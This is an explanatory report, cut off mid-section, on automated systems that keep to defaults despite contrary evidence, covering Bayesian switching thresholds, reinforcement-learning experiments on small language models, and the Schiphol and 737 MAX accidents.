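# Automated systems that keep to their defaults despite contrary signals

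## What it means for a machine to keep to its default

Automated systems keep to their defaults until something makes them change. A thermostat heats to a set temperature, an autopilot holds a course, and a software assistant follows its initial instructions. Usually this is what people want. It becomes a problem when conditions change, or differ from what the designers assumed, and the machine continues as before despite available evidence against its behaviour. Engineers and mathematicians have warned of this problem for more than seventy years. It has contributed to fatal aviation accidents, and researchers now look for it in artificial intelligence (AI) as well.

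How often automated systems keep to their defaults despite contrary signals, why they do so, and whether people in the same position do better are separate questions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Everyday words such as "stubborn" don't help much, because they cover faults with different causes. A household example is enough to define more exact terms.

### A heating controller with a stuck thermometer

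Suppose a house has a gas boiler, a thermometer in the hall, and a controller that runs the boiler while the thermometer reads below 20 °C and stops it at 20 °C. If the thermometer sticks at 17 °C, the boiler keeps running even as the rooms warm past 20 °C and then 26 °C. The controller still works and follows its rule exactly, but the thermometer reading no longer matches the temperature of the house.

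The *default* is what a system does, or the value it uses, unless something makes it change. Here the default is to burn gas while the reading is under 20. This relies on a less obvious default, which is to use the hall reading as the temperature of the house. A *contrary signal* is information available in the situation that counts against the default. Here the contrary signals are a second thermometer in the bedroom, an occupant opening windows in January, and the hall reading itself, since a thermometer that has not moved a tenth of a degree in five hours of heating is probably broken.

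*Persistence* means continuing with the default after a contrary signal has become available. It is an error only when the signal was strong enough to justify a change. On a freezing day with the front door open, a boiler should keep running if the temperature reading has not moved after twenty minutes, but it should stop if the reading still has not moved after five hours.

A *monitor* is a part of the system, or a separate device, that checks whether the default is still working. A timer that trips when the boiler has run for two hours without any rise in the reading would do. The controller then needs something else to do, a *fallback*, such as ten minutes of heat in every hour whatever the thermometer reads. An *override* is an action by a person or another system that stops, replaces or corrects what the automation is doing, like switching the boiler off at the wall. *Authority* is how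 much a system can do before something else can limit or reverse it. A controller on a small electric heater has little. The same controller on a large boiler, in a house whose owners are away for a month, has a good deal more, and the same stuck thermometer does more damage. (Had it stuck at 21, the boiler would have stayed off and the pipes might have frozen.)

Two human habits are easy to confuse with a machine's persistence. The first is leaving settings alone. Many householders never change the temperature that the installer chose, and this would be true even if the controller worked perfectly. The second is trusting machines too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and note that it can lead people to favour the system's output even against contradictory information. An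 article on the ethics of the subject, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, separates a weak form, in which the user does not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which the user is aware of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. An occupant shows the weak form if she never looks at the bedroom thermometer, and the strong form if she feels the heat but still believes the display when it reads 17. In both cases she misses a chance to override the controller, but she does not cause its persistence, which would have happened in an empty house too.

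### Wiener's warning and its restatement

The best-known name for the general fault comes from *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal-minded", and that people should not let it decide their conduct unless they have first examined the laws of its action. He did not think learning would cure the fault, because a machine that learns is in no way obliged to make decisions its owners would have made or would accept. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as consolation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener had made a related point in a 1949 essay, where he wrote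 that machines will do what people ask of them, which may not be what people ought to have asked.

Those passages are mostly about machines that supplied the wrong thing because somebody asked for it. Wiener's account of feedback, in the same book, is closer to the case of the stuck thermometer. He defined feedback as the control of a machine by its actual performance rather than its expected performance, and he called the parts that report the performance "tell-tales" or monitors. In his example, an elevator's landing door should open only if the car is actually there, because something may have detained the car despite its orders and a passenger may step into an empty shaft. Two years earlier, in *Cybernetics*, he had made the same point with a railway signalman, who cannot assume that the switches have moved with his levers because they may have frozen in place. The signalman has to act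 on the telltales in the signal tower, which show each switch's real position.

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) restate the warning as a mismatch between a system's model of the world and the world it is in. They call a system literal-minded if it cannot tell whether the two match. Its actions are right for the modeled world but do harm because the real one is different. The title also names conditions that make this mismatch dangerous. A strong system has the authority to act on its own, and a silent one gives people little indication of what it is doing or will do next. Dekker and Woods add that such systems are often hard to redirect once somebody has noticed the trouble. Their main case is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software acted on bad sensor data.

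They observe that after an accident of this kind, many people maintain that the automation did not fail, because they count only the control software as "the automation" and exclude the sensors, the alerts and the means of taking over. By that definition, the boiler's heating controller passes every test while the house overheats.

In the paper, Dekker and Woods argue from cases. They call the risk inescapable and hold that such incidents occur regularly, but accident files cannot show how regularly, because nobody investigates the flights on which the default was right. The cases do support the narrower claim that a machine can do serious harm while its software works as specified. In a set of lecture slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) extends the warning to AI agents, programs that take actions on their own. He argues that more capable agents will receive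 more authority, so the same mismatch will have larger consequences. The detailed findings about automation in the slides come from aviation, so the claim about AI agents is an analogy, though a reasonable one.

### Four points at which a contrary signal is lost

A contrary signal can be lost at any of four points before it changes what a machine does. This four-point classification is original to this report, and later sections use it.

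The machine may never receive the signal. If the hall thermometer is stuck and the house has no other instrument, the controller cannot detect the heat in the rooms. Wiener gives the dancing figures on a music box as an extreme case. The mechanism drives them without any feedback from the outside world, so nothing that happens after one step affects the next. An elevator door that opens on a schedule also lacks this feedback.

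The machine may sense the signal and then discard or forget it. Suppose the bedroom thermometer correctly reports 27 while the hall thermometer is stuck at 17. If the controller's software rejects as faulty any reading more than five degrees away from the hall's, a sensible rule on most days, it discards the true reading and keeps the false one. A controller that stores only the latest reading forgets the signal instead. It receives a plausible 17 every minute and has no record showing that the number hasn't changed since breakfast.

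A machine may record a signal but still keep to its default because another rule overrides that signal. The controller logs a correct reading of 27 degrees from the bedroom and even lights an overheating lamp, but a frost-protection rule ranks higher, probably to prevent burst pipes, and requires the boiler to burn whenever the hall thermometer reads below 18. Replacing the faulty hall thermometer would solve the problem, but adding one in the kitchen would not, because the frost rule uses only the hall reading.

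A person may know that something is wrong and still be unable to stop the machine. For example, an occupant turns the dial down from 20 to 18, but the boiler keeps burning because the reading is 17, and the switch that would stop it is in a locked cellar. Woods reports a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that automated systems can constrain, counteract or override a crew's attempts to rescue a worsening situation. Limits on human control also have a purpose, because a person who can stop a machine at any moment can also stop it when it is acting correctly. In Wiener's example, interlocked levers prevent a signalman from choosing some of the more disastrous combinations.

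Each loss needs its own repair. A second thermometer doesn't help someone who is locked out of the cellar, and an emergency switch doesn't help if nobody is home to press it. A single accident can also involve several of these losses. The difference between discarding a signal and outweighing it is clear only when someone can read the system's rules, as an engineer can with a boiler controller. In a large neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, a contrary message may be present in the input but have no visible effect on the output, and an outside observer often cannot tell whether the network dropped the message or gave it too little weight.

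### Why defaults exist, and the opposite error

Designers still have good reasons to use defaults. A default is fast because the controller only compares two numbers and doesn't have to reassess the state of the house. It is also predictable, and people can supervise a machine, or write a procedure around it, only if they know roughly what it will do. Finally, a default resists noise, the small random errors in any measurement. If the boiler responded to every small change in the thermometer reading, each opening of the front door would switch it on and off again. Designers therefore leave a gap between the two switching points, say on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5, so that the controller ignores small contrary signals within that range.

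The opposite error to persistence is dropping a sound default because of a false signal, or reacting too strongly to a true one. A *false alarm* is a signal or monitor indicating that the default has failed when it has not. Wiener recognized the danger of over-reaction from the start, and illustrated both failures with two patients whose muscles are healthy. One has a disease of the spinal cord and gets no messages from his legs about where they are. The other gets such messages but has an injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that seems to proportion movements to them. He over-corrects, and spills all the water from a glass before he gets it to his mouth. Wiener noted that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing in a similar way.

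*Cybernetics* explains the swings mathematically. Let A stand for what a machine does to its input, and let the feedback subtract λ times the machine's output from that input. The whole system then behaves as A/(1 + λA), and for some combinations of A and λ it oscillates without limit. In the simplest case A is a pure delay, and Wiener found that the feedback stays stable only while λ is below 1. Suppose a gust of cold air pushes the house 4 degrees below its setting, and each hour's correction is λ times the previous hour's deviation, in the other direction. With λ at 0.5, the house goes to 2 degrees above, then 1 below, then half a degree above, and settles. With λ at 1.5, it goes to 6 above, 9 below and 13.5 above, even though every reading is accurate and the controller acts on all of them.

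Monitors have the same problem as the systems they watch. If the boiler's timer is cut from two hours to twenty minutes, it will catch a stuck thermometer sooner but will also trip on more cold mornings when nothing is wrong. The re-analysis that Woods reports found that safeguards could delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis when they missed a failure, and could lead crews to take inappropriate actions when they gave false alerts.

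When a system uses a single threshold, reducing one error increases the other. Language models, the programs that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT, fit this pattern less well, because the same model can make both errors. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told the model that a second language model, of stated accuracy, had chosen the same answer or the opposite one, or they withheld the second model's answer. The first model then chose again. The second model did not exist, so the experimenters could set its answers and accuracy freely. They could also hide the first model's own initial answer from it, removing all trace of the earlier choice, which is impossible with a human subject.

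Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when its first choice was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. Some of the changes in the hidden condition are chance, because the model's output varies from run to run, but the gap is large. Seeing its earlier answer made the model more likely to keep it. Yet the models tested also gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues could call this reaction excessive only because they could compare it with the shift in confidence that probability theory prescribes when an adviser of known accuracy disagrees. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview, so the percentages may not carry over.

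## How much contrary evidence should end a default

In simple cases, whether a contrary signal is strong enough to justify a change depends on how often the default fails by bad luck, how likely it was beforehand that conditions had changed, and how bad each kind of mistake is. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle that fixes all three quantities and used it to measure how small language models weigh what they learned in training against fresh evidence.

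### The key, the hammer and the chest

In a game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie next to it. Normally the key opens the chest 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In 5 percent of cases the lock has changed, and then the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key has failed cannot tell whether the key jammed or the lock has changed.

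Among 1,000 such chests, 50 have a changed lock. A first try with the key fails on all 50 and on a fifth of the other 950, which is 190. Of the 240 chests where the key has failed once, 50 have a changed lock, or 21 percent. A second try fails on the same 50 and on a fifth of the 190, which is 38, so the share rises to 50 in 88, or 57 percent. After a third failure, it is 87 percent.

The general formula uses v for the *prior*, meaning how likely the player takes a changed lock to be before seeing the latest evidence, and k for the number of failures. The belief that the lock has changed is then

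v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

where 0.2 is the chance that a good key fails by bad luck. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The arithmetic is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 19, and each failure multiplies them by five, because a failure is certain if the lock has changed and has a one-in-five chance if it has not. That gives 5 to 19, then 25 to 19, then 125 to 19.

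Suppose the player has one attempt left and believes with probability p that the lock has changed. The hammer opens the chest with probability p, and the key opens it with probability 0.8(1 − p), since the lock must be normal and the key must not jam. The two are equal when p is about 0.44, and above that the hammer is the better choice. After one failure, the hammer would succeed 21 percent of the time and the key 63 percent. After two failures, the hammer would succeed 57 percent of the time and the key 35 percent, so switching is justified after two failures but not after one. The threshold is below one half because the key sometimes jams in a normal lock, while the hammer always works on a changed one.

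Which tool the player tries next matters because only one attempt is left. If two attempts were left after the first failure, the player could use each tool once, in either order, and the chest would open 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for trying the key twice more. So testing the default again does little harm while there is still time to use the alternative afterwards.

The number of failures needed also depends on how noisy the default is. If the key jammed only once in a hundred tries, a single failure would raise the belief from 5 to 84 percent, and the player should switch at once. If it jammed half the time, it would take four failures. Software testing is often closer to the noisy case. Google reported some years ago that when a passing test began to fail, about 84 percent of cases involved a "flaky" test, one that sometimes fails when nothing in the code has changed.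 A single failure there is weak evidence, and rerunning the test is usually better than rewriting the program.

The formula also treats the failures as independent, which they may not be. A bent key that has jammed once will probably jam again. If it does so six times in ten, two failures leave 50 changed locks against 114 normal ones, and the probability that the lock was changed is 30 percent instead of 57. Switching is still just worthwhile on the last attempt, because a key that tends to stay jammed is less likely to work even in a normal lock, which lowers the threshold to 29 percent. The same problem affects evidence in favour of a default. If the heating controller with the stuck thermometer treated each minute's reading of 17 °C as independent evidence, it would soon assign almost 100 percent probability to the false conclusion that the house was cold.

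### When one mistake costs more than the other

In the puzzle, the player loses the game either by switching wrongly or by staying wrongly. For most machines, one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a machine can stop or continue, and that stopping unnecessarily means a loss of 1 while continuing into a hazard means a loss of 99. If p is the estimated probability that the hazard is real, the expected loss is 1 − p for stopping and 99p for continuing. These are equal at p = 0.01, so the machine should stop once p rises above 1 percent, even though the hazard is still very unlikely at that point.

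In general, the threshold is the cost of an unnecessary stop divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of failing to stop when needed. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with five pairs of these costs. The table applies those pairs, and the 1-to-99 case, to the evidence from the chest, with a 5 percent prior and a one-in-five chance of each failure happening by bad luck.

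| Cost of an unnecessary stop | Cost of continuing after the default has failed | Belief at which stopping pays | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 83% | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 17% | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 1 |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 0 |

The same evidence can justify stopping after one failure or continuing after three. In the last row, the 5 percent prior is already above the threshold, so a machine with that threshold should check its default before it starts, without waiting for a failure. A threshold this low causes many false alarms. At a belief of exactly 1 percent, 99 stops in 100 are unnecessary.

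A system should sometimes act on the less likely possibility, which is an old result in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment although the payment is probably legitimate. In the example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2 percent of the amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 4 percent, but a $20 payment only when it is above 34 percent. A threshold that an engineer sets once, for typical conditions, will therefore be wrong whenever the stakes are unusual.

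A system may also have a sound belief and fail to act on it. When Yamin and colleagues asked small language models for a direct answer, between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability the model gave in the same response.

### How persistence comes to look reasonable

A machine or an organization can do this arithmetic correctly and still keep to its default for far too long if it starts from a bad number. The prior is the easiest number to get wrong, because the event is too rare for anyone to have much experience of it. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers.

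Suppose a warning light always comes on before such a loss and also comes on in one safe flight out of five. Each independent warning then multiplies the odds by five, as a failed key does. If the costs are again 1 and 99, the threshold is 1 percent. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 is at the threshold before any warning. Someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 can see four independent warnings, reach a belief of 0.6 percent, and correctly conclude from that starting point that the flight should go ahead. A fifth warning would raise the belief to 3 percent and change the decision.

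Feynman pointed out that if the odds of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100,000, one could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By a statistical rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 flights without a loss. The Shuttle had completed 24, which was compatible with a loss rate of more than 1 in 10.

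If the prior v is exactly zero, the formula gives zero however large k becomes, so no amount of evidence can end the default. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule. Few engineers would write down a zero, but a programmer can produce the same effect by leaving out instructions for a failed sensor, because the controller then treats the sensor as certain to be right.

A designer who misjudges how bad each error is will set the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose the designer assigns a loss of 1 to both an unnecessary stop and a missed hazard, when the true loss from a missed hazard is 99. After one failure like the chest's, the estimated probability of a hazard is 21 percent. The designer's figures give an expected loss of 0.21 for continuing and 0.79 for stopping, so continuing looks like the careful choice. The true expected loss from continuing is about 20.6,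 or 26 times that of stopping.

A system may keep to its default because its prior probability that the default is wrong is too low, because that prior is zero, or because the designer has put the threshold for abandoning the default in the wrong place. These faults look alike from outside but need different repairs. A better sensor makes each warning stronger evidence, which can overcome a prior that is too low. It cannot overcome a prior of zero, and it does little when the threshold is in the wrong place.

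### Small models trained on nine million games

Researchers who study commercial language models rarely know the model's prior, and with noisy evidence they often do not know the right answer either. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided both problems by writing all the training data themselves. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million games, written in a simplified language of 108 words and symbols. Each model was a GPT, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and had 10.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The games covered 39 rules like the one linking chest and key, such as a torch melting an ice wall. They used nine of these rules for testing. The alternative tool was always the normal tool for some other obstacle, so the hammer itself was not unusual.

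The games came from a scripted player that tried the normal tool first and, after each failure, switched to the hammer with a probability equal to the calculated belief. After two failures, it used the hammer in 57 percent of games. Psychologists call this probability matching, and people often do it too. It is poor play because, on the last attempt after two failures, matching opens the chest 47 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for always using the hammer. The training games combined correct beliefs with mediocre decisions, so the researchers could see which of the two any later training would improve.

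Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested each model at a point where the key had failed k times and measured the probability the model assigned to each tool. The hammer's share of the total was 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two, compared with calculated beliefs of 21 and 57 percent. For rules that appeared often in training, the models were off by less than two percentage points on average, and they gave the alternative a higher share when the rule changed more often. For rules that appeared in only 900 games, the probabilities moved less after each failure. At this stage the models showed no general tendency to keep to the default too long, and their choices, including how they hedged, closely followed the training games.

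The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the attempts that earn a reward become more likely. The reward was 1 for leaving the room within a limit of four to seven moves, and 0 otherwise. Training did not always strengthen the default, even though the key usually works and so earns most of the rewards. For a rule that changed 5 percent of the time, training lowered the hammer's share after one failure from 22 to 10 percent but raised its share after two failures from 56 to 77 percent. For a rule that changed 30 percent of the time, one failure is already enough to justify switching, and training raised the hammer's share after one failure from 67 to 84 percent.

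Each of these shifts is toward the better bet. On new problems, the training closed between 74 and 95 percent of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible play. It also made the models worse at expressing belief, because the reward depended only on the choice. A 77 percent share on the hammer no longer means a 77 percent chance that the lock has changed, so reading the output as a probability is misleading.

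### Why a rare switch can become rarer

The training games for these models already included plenty of timely switching. In further experiments, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added a second scripted player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times. By changing the mix of players, they could vary how often the games included a switch after two failures, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000.

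At a rate of once in 23, the model learned to switch in nine of ten training runs that used small groups of attempts. At once in 232 or rarer, it learned to switch in none of 90 runs, and reinforcement learning reduced its initially small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The model became more persistent, although switching was the right choice and the reward favoured it.

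This happens because the training algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If the model tries four times to open a chest with a changed lock, and three attempts use the key and fail while one uses the hammer and succeeds, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempt scores 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while the others score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all four attempts use the key, every reward equals the average of zero, so the model doesn't change. Meanwhile, using the key keeps earning rewards on chests with normal locks, which are far more common.

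In 138 of 210 runs, the model did not learn to switch tools on any of the nine test rules. In 53 it learned to switch on all nine, and in 19 on only some. In one run, the model's probability of switching on a particular rule rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried the alternative on that rule during training. This is probably because it learned a general skill, trying the other tool when the usual one fails, and successes on any rule strengthened that skill. The researchers have not examined the networks' internals to confirm this.

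Before training starts, one can calculate a run's odds of learning to switch, even though which runs succeed looks like chance. If q is the probability that a single attempt switches in time and wins, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of groups with a win. When that number is about 35, the run has an even chance of learning to switch. At 10 the chance is about one in ten, and at 80 about nine in ten.

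Runs with very large groups rarely learned to switch because few of their groups could succeed. A standard run had 102,400 attempts. When these were divided into groups of 4 or 16, nine runs in ten learned to switch, but with groups of 256 only one in ten did. Groups of 256 allow only 400 problems. About 20 of those have a changed lock, and only about half of the 20 have a move limit high enough to allow a switch after two or three failures. This leaves roughly ten groups that could succeed, regardless of how many attempts succeed within each one. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned to switch.

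The count also suggests that some runs in which the switch seemed out of reach needed more training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated the training at the once-in-232 level with four and eight times the budget. Fifteen of the 20 runs learned to switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of learning it, according to the formula. Spending the budget on one continuous run succeeded in nine of ten attempts, compared with three of ten when it was split among eight restarts from the original model.

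This bears on whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often, which *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes as still debated. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, models without such training catch up with trained ones when both get tens or hundreds of tries, which favours the second view. In a controlled study with 100-million-parameter models, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning carried arithmetic skills into a new context when that context made up about 1 percent or more of a key part of the earlier training data, but not when it made up 0.1 percent or less. Both findings are compatible with the chest experiments. The arithmetic study used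 a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, so its lower limit may partly reflect that amount, as the once-in-232 limit did.

### How far the puzzle reaches

The calculation of belief and threshold holds for any system whose numbers are known, but the figure of 35 groups is specific to one puzzle and one training recipe. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the recipe in twelve ways over 910 runs, the number of groups always predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems. However, a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) required two to three times as many groups. Their fitted curve did not predict results well for recipes outside the range they had tried.

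The largest model had 85 million parameters, all the experiments used one family of training algorithms, and the only conflict tested was between a habit and the model's own failed attempts. Reinforcement learning took place in the same world as the original training, with locks changing at the same rate. The experiments therefore don't test a model whose prior has gone out of date, which is the more worrying case for a machine that stays in service for years.

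The researchers also ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an openly published model about 80 times larger than their largest, which learned its defaults from ordinary text. After a single failure, it switched tools 95 percent of the time when the usual link between tool and obstacle was weak, and 74 percent when it was strong. Given the puzzle's 5 percent prior, one failure does not justify switching, so on this evidence the larger model seems more inclined to drop a default too early than to keep it too long. However, the model may have had a different prior. It also won only 60 percent of games in which nothing had changed, mostly because its replies were not valid moves, and the researchers could not run their reinforcement learning on it.

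## Accident investigations of aircraft, a test car and a trading system

Unlike the researchers who built the chest puzzle, accident investigators rarely know the odds, but they often have recordings of the readings a machine received, what it did with them and how people responded. Automation kept to a default that no longer fitted the situation in four airliner crashes and one car crash that killed a total of 620 people between 1994 and 2019. In all five crashes, and in a trading failure that cost one firm more than $460 million, the software that did the damage ran as programmed.

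### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people aboard was descending towards Schiphol airport near Amsterdam. The right-hand autopilot was steering. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, was meant to hold the 144 knots the crew had selected. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The right one read correctly, but the left one read −8 feet.

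The autothrottle used the left altimeter by default. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), it switches to the right one only if the left system detects an error in itself. The left system had classed −8 feet as a valid reading, so the autothrottle never received the correct height.

A 737's autothrottle normally cuts the engines to idle just before touchdown, once the measured height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out far enough and a few other conditions hold. A false reading of −8 feet met the height condition long before the aircraft was near the runway, and the engines went to idle as the aircraft began to follow the glide path, the sloping route down to the runway. The autopilot was using the correct height from the right-hand altimeter, and it kept the aircraft on the glide path by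 raising the nose as the speed fell. This made the loss of thrust harder to notice, because an aircraft that stays on its path can look normal until it is almost too slow to fly.

The pilots still had several signs of trouble. The captain's display showed −8 feet, and both pilots' displays showed the word RETARD, the name of the landing mode. The speed dropped below 144 knots at 750 feet, and at 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and flashed. The crew were still working through the landing checklist, although the airline's rules required them to abandon the approach if they had not finished it by 1,000 feet. They reacted only at 460 feet, when the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, warned that the wings were about to lose lift.

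The first officer correctly pushed the column and the throttle levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, which probably interrupted the first officer's push on the levers. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds after the warning began, the levers went fully forward, but by then the aircraft had stalled about 350 feet above the ground. It hit a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine people and injuring 120.

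Since 2004, Boeing had warned crews in a flight preparation manual not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach if a radio altimeter was out of order before departure. After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked whether the same rule should apply when an altimeter failed in flight. Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and this one had triggered no alert. It added that the aircraft had two identical systems so that one could take over from the other. This design had a weakness, because the second altimeter was a backup only for failures that the first one detected in itself. The Board accepted that the pilots' checklist book might be the wrong place for a warning, but said Boeing should have told pilots about the problem in 2004.

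### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On Boeing's later 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also relied on one of two sensors. MCAS lowered the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. It did this by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on Lion Air 610.

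Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. The day before, an engineer in Denpasar had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor because speed and altitude warnings kept appearing on the captain's display. Tests later found an intermittent break in the old sensor's wiring, a kind of fault the aircraft could detect because it monitors the sensor's circuits. The replacement produced no fault message after installation, but on the accident flight its readings differed from the right sensor's by about 21 degrees. The engineer had not recorded the values from the installation test, and the photographs he or she supplied as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft.

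The left stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway and continued, with one short break, until the end of the flight. Just under two minutes after lift-off, the flaps were fully retracted and MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The trim went from 6.1 to 3.8 on a scale of about 17 units, where 0 is fully nose-down. The crew trimmed the nose up and extended the flaps.

Nearly five minutes after lift-off, the flaps were up again. During the next five and a quarter minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times, and each time the crew, usually the captain, trimmed it back up with the switches on the control wheel. After these corrections, the trim was mostly above 5 units. The switches stopped MCAS at once but also reset it. If the sensor's angle reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches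 to bring the aircraft fully back into balance.

MCAS received the pilots' corrections but kept no record of them. A single fault caused all 21 corrections, so they were not independent evidence, but a function that counted them could have stopped itself after as few as three. Without such a count, the crew had to counter every MCAS activation. About ten minutes after lift-off, the captain asked the first officer to take over the controls. The table gives KNKT's figures for the last full cycles of MCAS activation and pilot correction.

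| Time after lift-off | Nose-down trim by MCAS | First officer's nose-up trim in reply | Trim recorded | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min 20 s | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 | not given |
| 10 min 35 s | 3 s | 5 s | 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 10 min 47 s | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 11 min 3 s | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

MCAS activated once more, and the recording ended 11 minutes and 14 seconds after lift-off. The aircraft had been descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

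On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing had disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS is meant to lower the nose when a pilot is pulling it too high. The pilots could have cut power to the trim motor with two switches beside the thrust levers, but they did not use them. The first officer needed more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed and was still reading it minutes later. The checklist was a reasonable choice because the left and right displays showed different speeds and altitudes, but the displays did not show the cause.

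The 737 MAX's specification required a warning, AOA DISAGREE, whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. By mistake, the delivered software showed the warning only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. The warning might not have saved the Lion Air flight, because its procedure contained no action for the crew to take. The crew would have learned from it that a sensor was wrong, but not that MCAS was using that sensor.

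Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. Ethiopia's preliminary report, published that April, described another false reading from the left sensor, about 75 degrees when the right one read about 15. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and regulators had told pilots to use the cutout switches, and this crew did. The switches stopped MCAS but also cut power to the electric trim, the easiest way to undo what MCAS had already done. The pilots had to turn the stabilizer by hand instead, and at the aircraft's high speed they reported that this was not working. The recorded data suggest that they then restored the power. They trimmed the nose up briefly, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

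Investigators still disagree about the crew's part in the second crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the crash to MCAS and the false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and repeated the objection in further comments (NTSB, 2023). The two explanations are compatible. MCAS started the dive in response to a false reading, and pilots who had controlled their speed and trimmed more fully might have kept the stabilizer controllable.

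The second crash led to a worldwide grounding of about 20 months. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, ordered the software changes in November 2020. The new software compares the readings of both sensors and, if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. MCAS can activate only once each time the aircraft enters a high angle of attack. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that a pilot can still control the nose with the column alone.

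Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors would have disabled MCAS on both accident flights. The limits on how often MCAS can activate and how far it can move the stabilizer protect against errors that the comparison misses, such as both sensors being wrong by the same amount. With only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is right, so the software may turn MCAS off when the angle really is dangerous. Regulators accepted this because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. A function that is dangerous to lose would need a third sensor or a better fallback.

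### China Airlines 140

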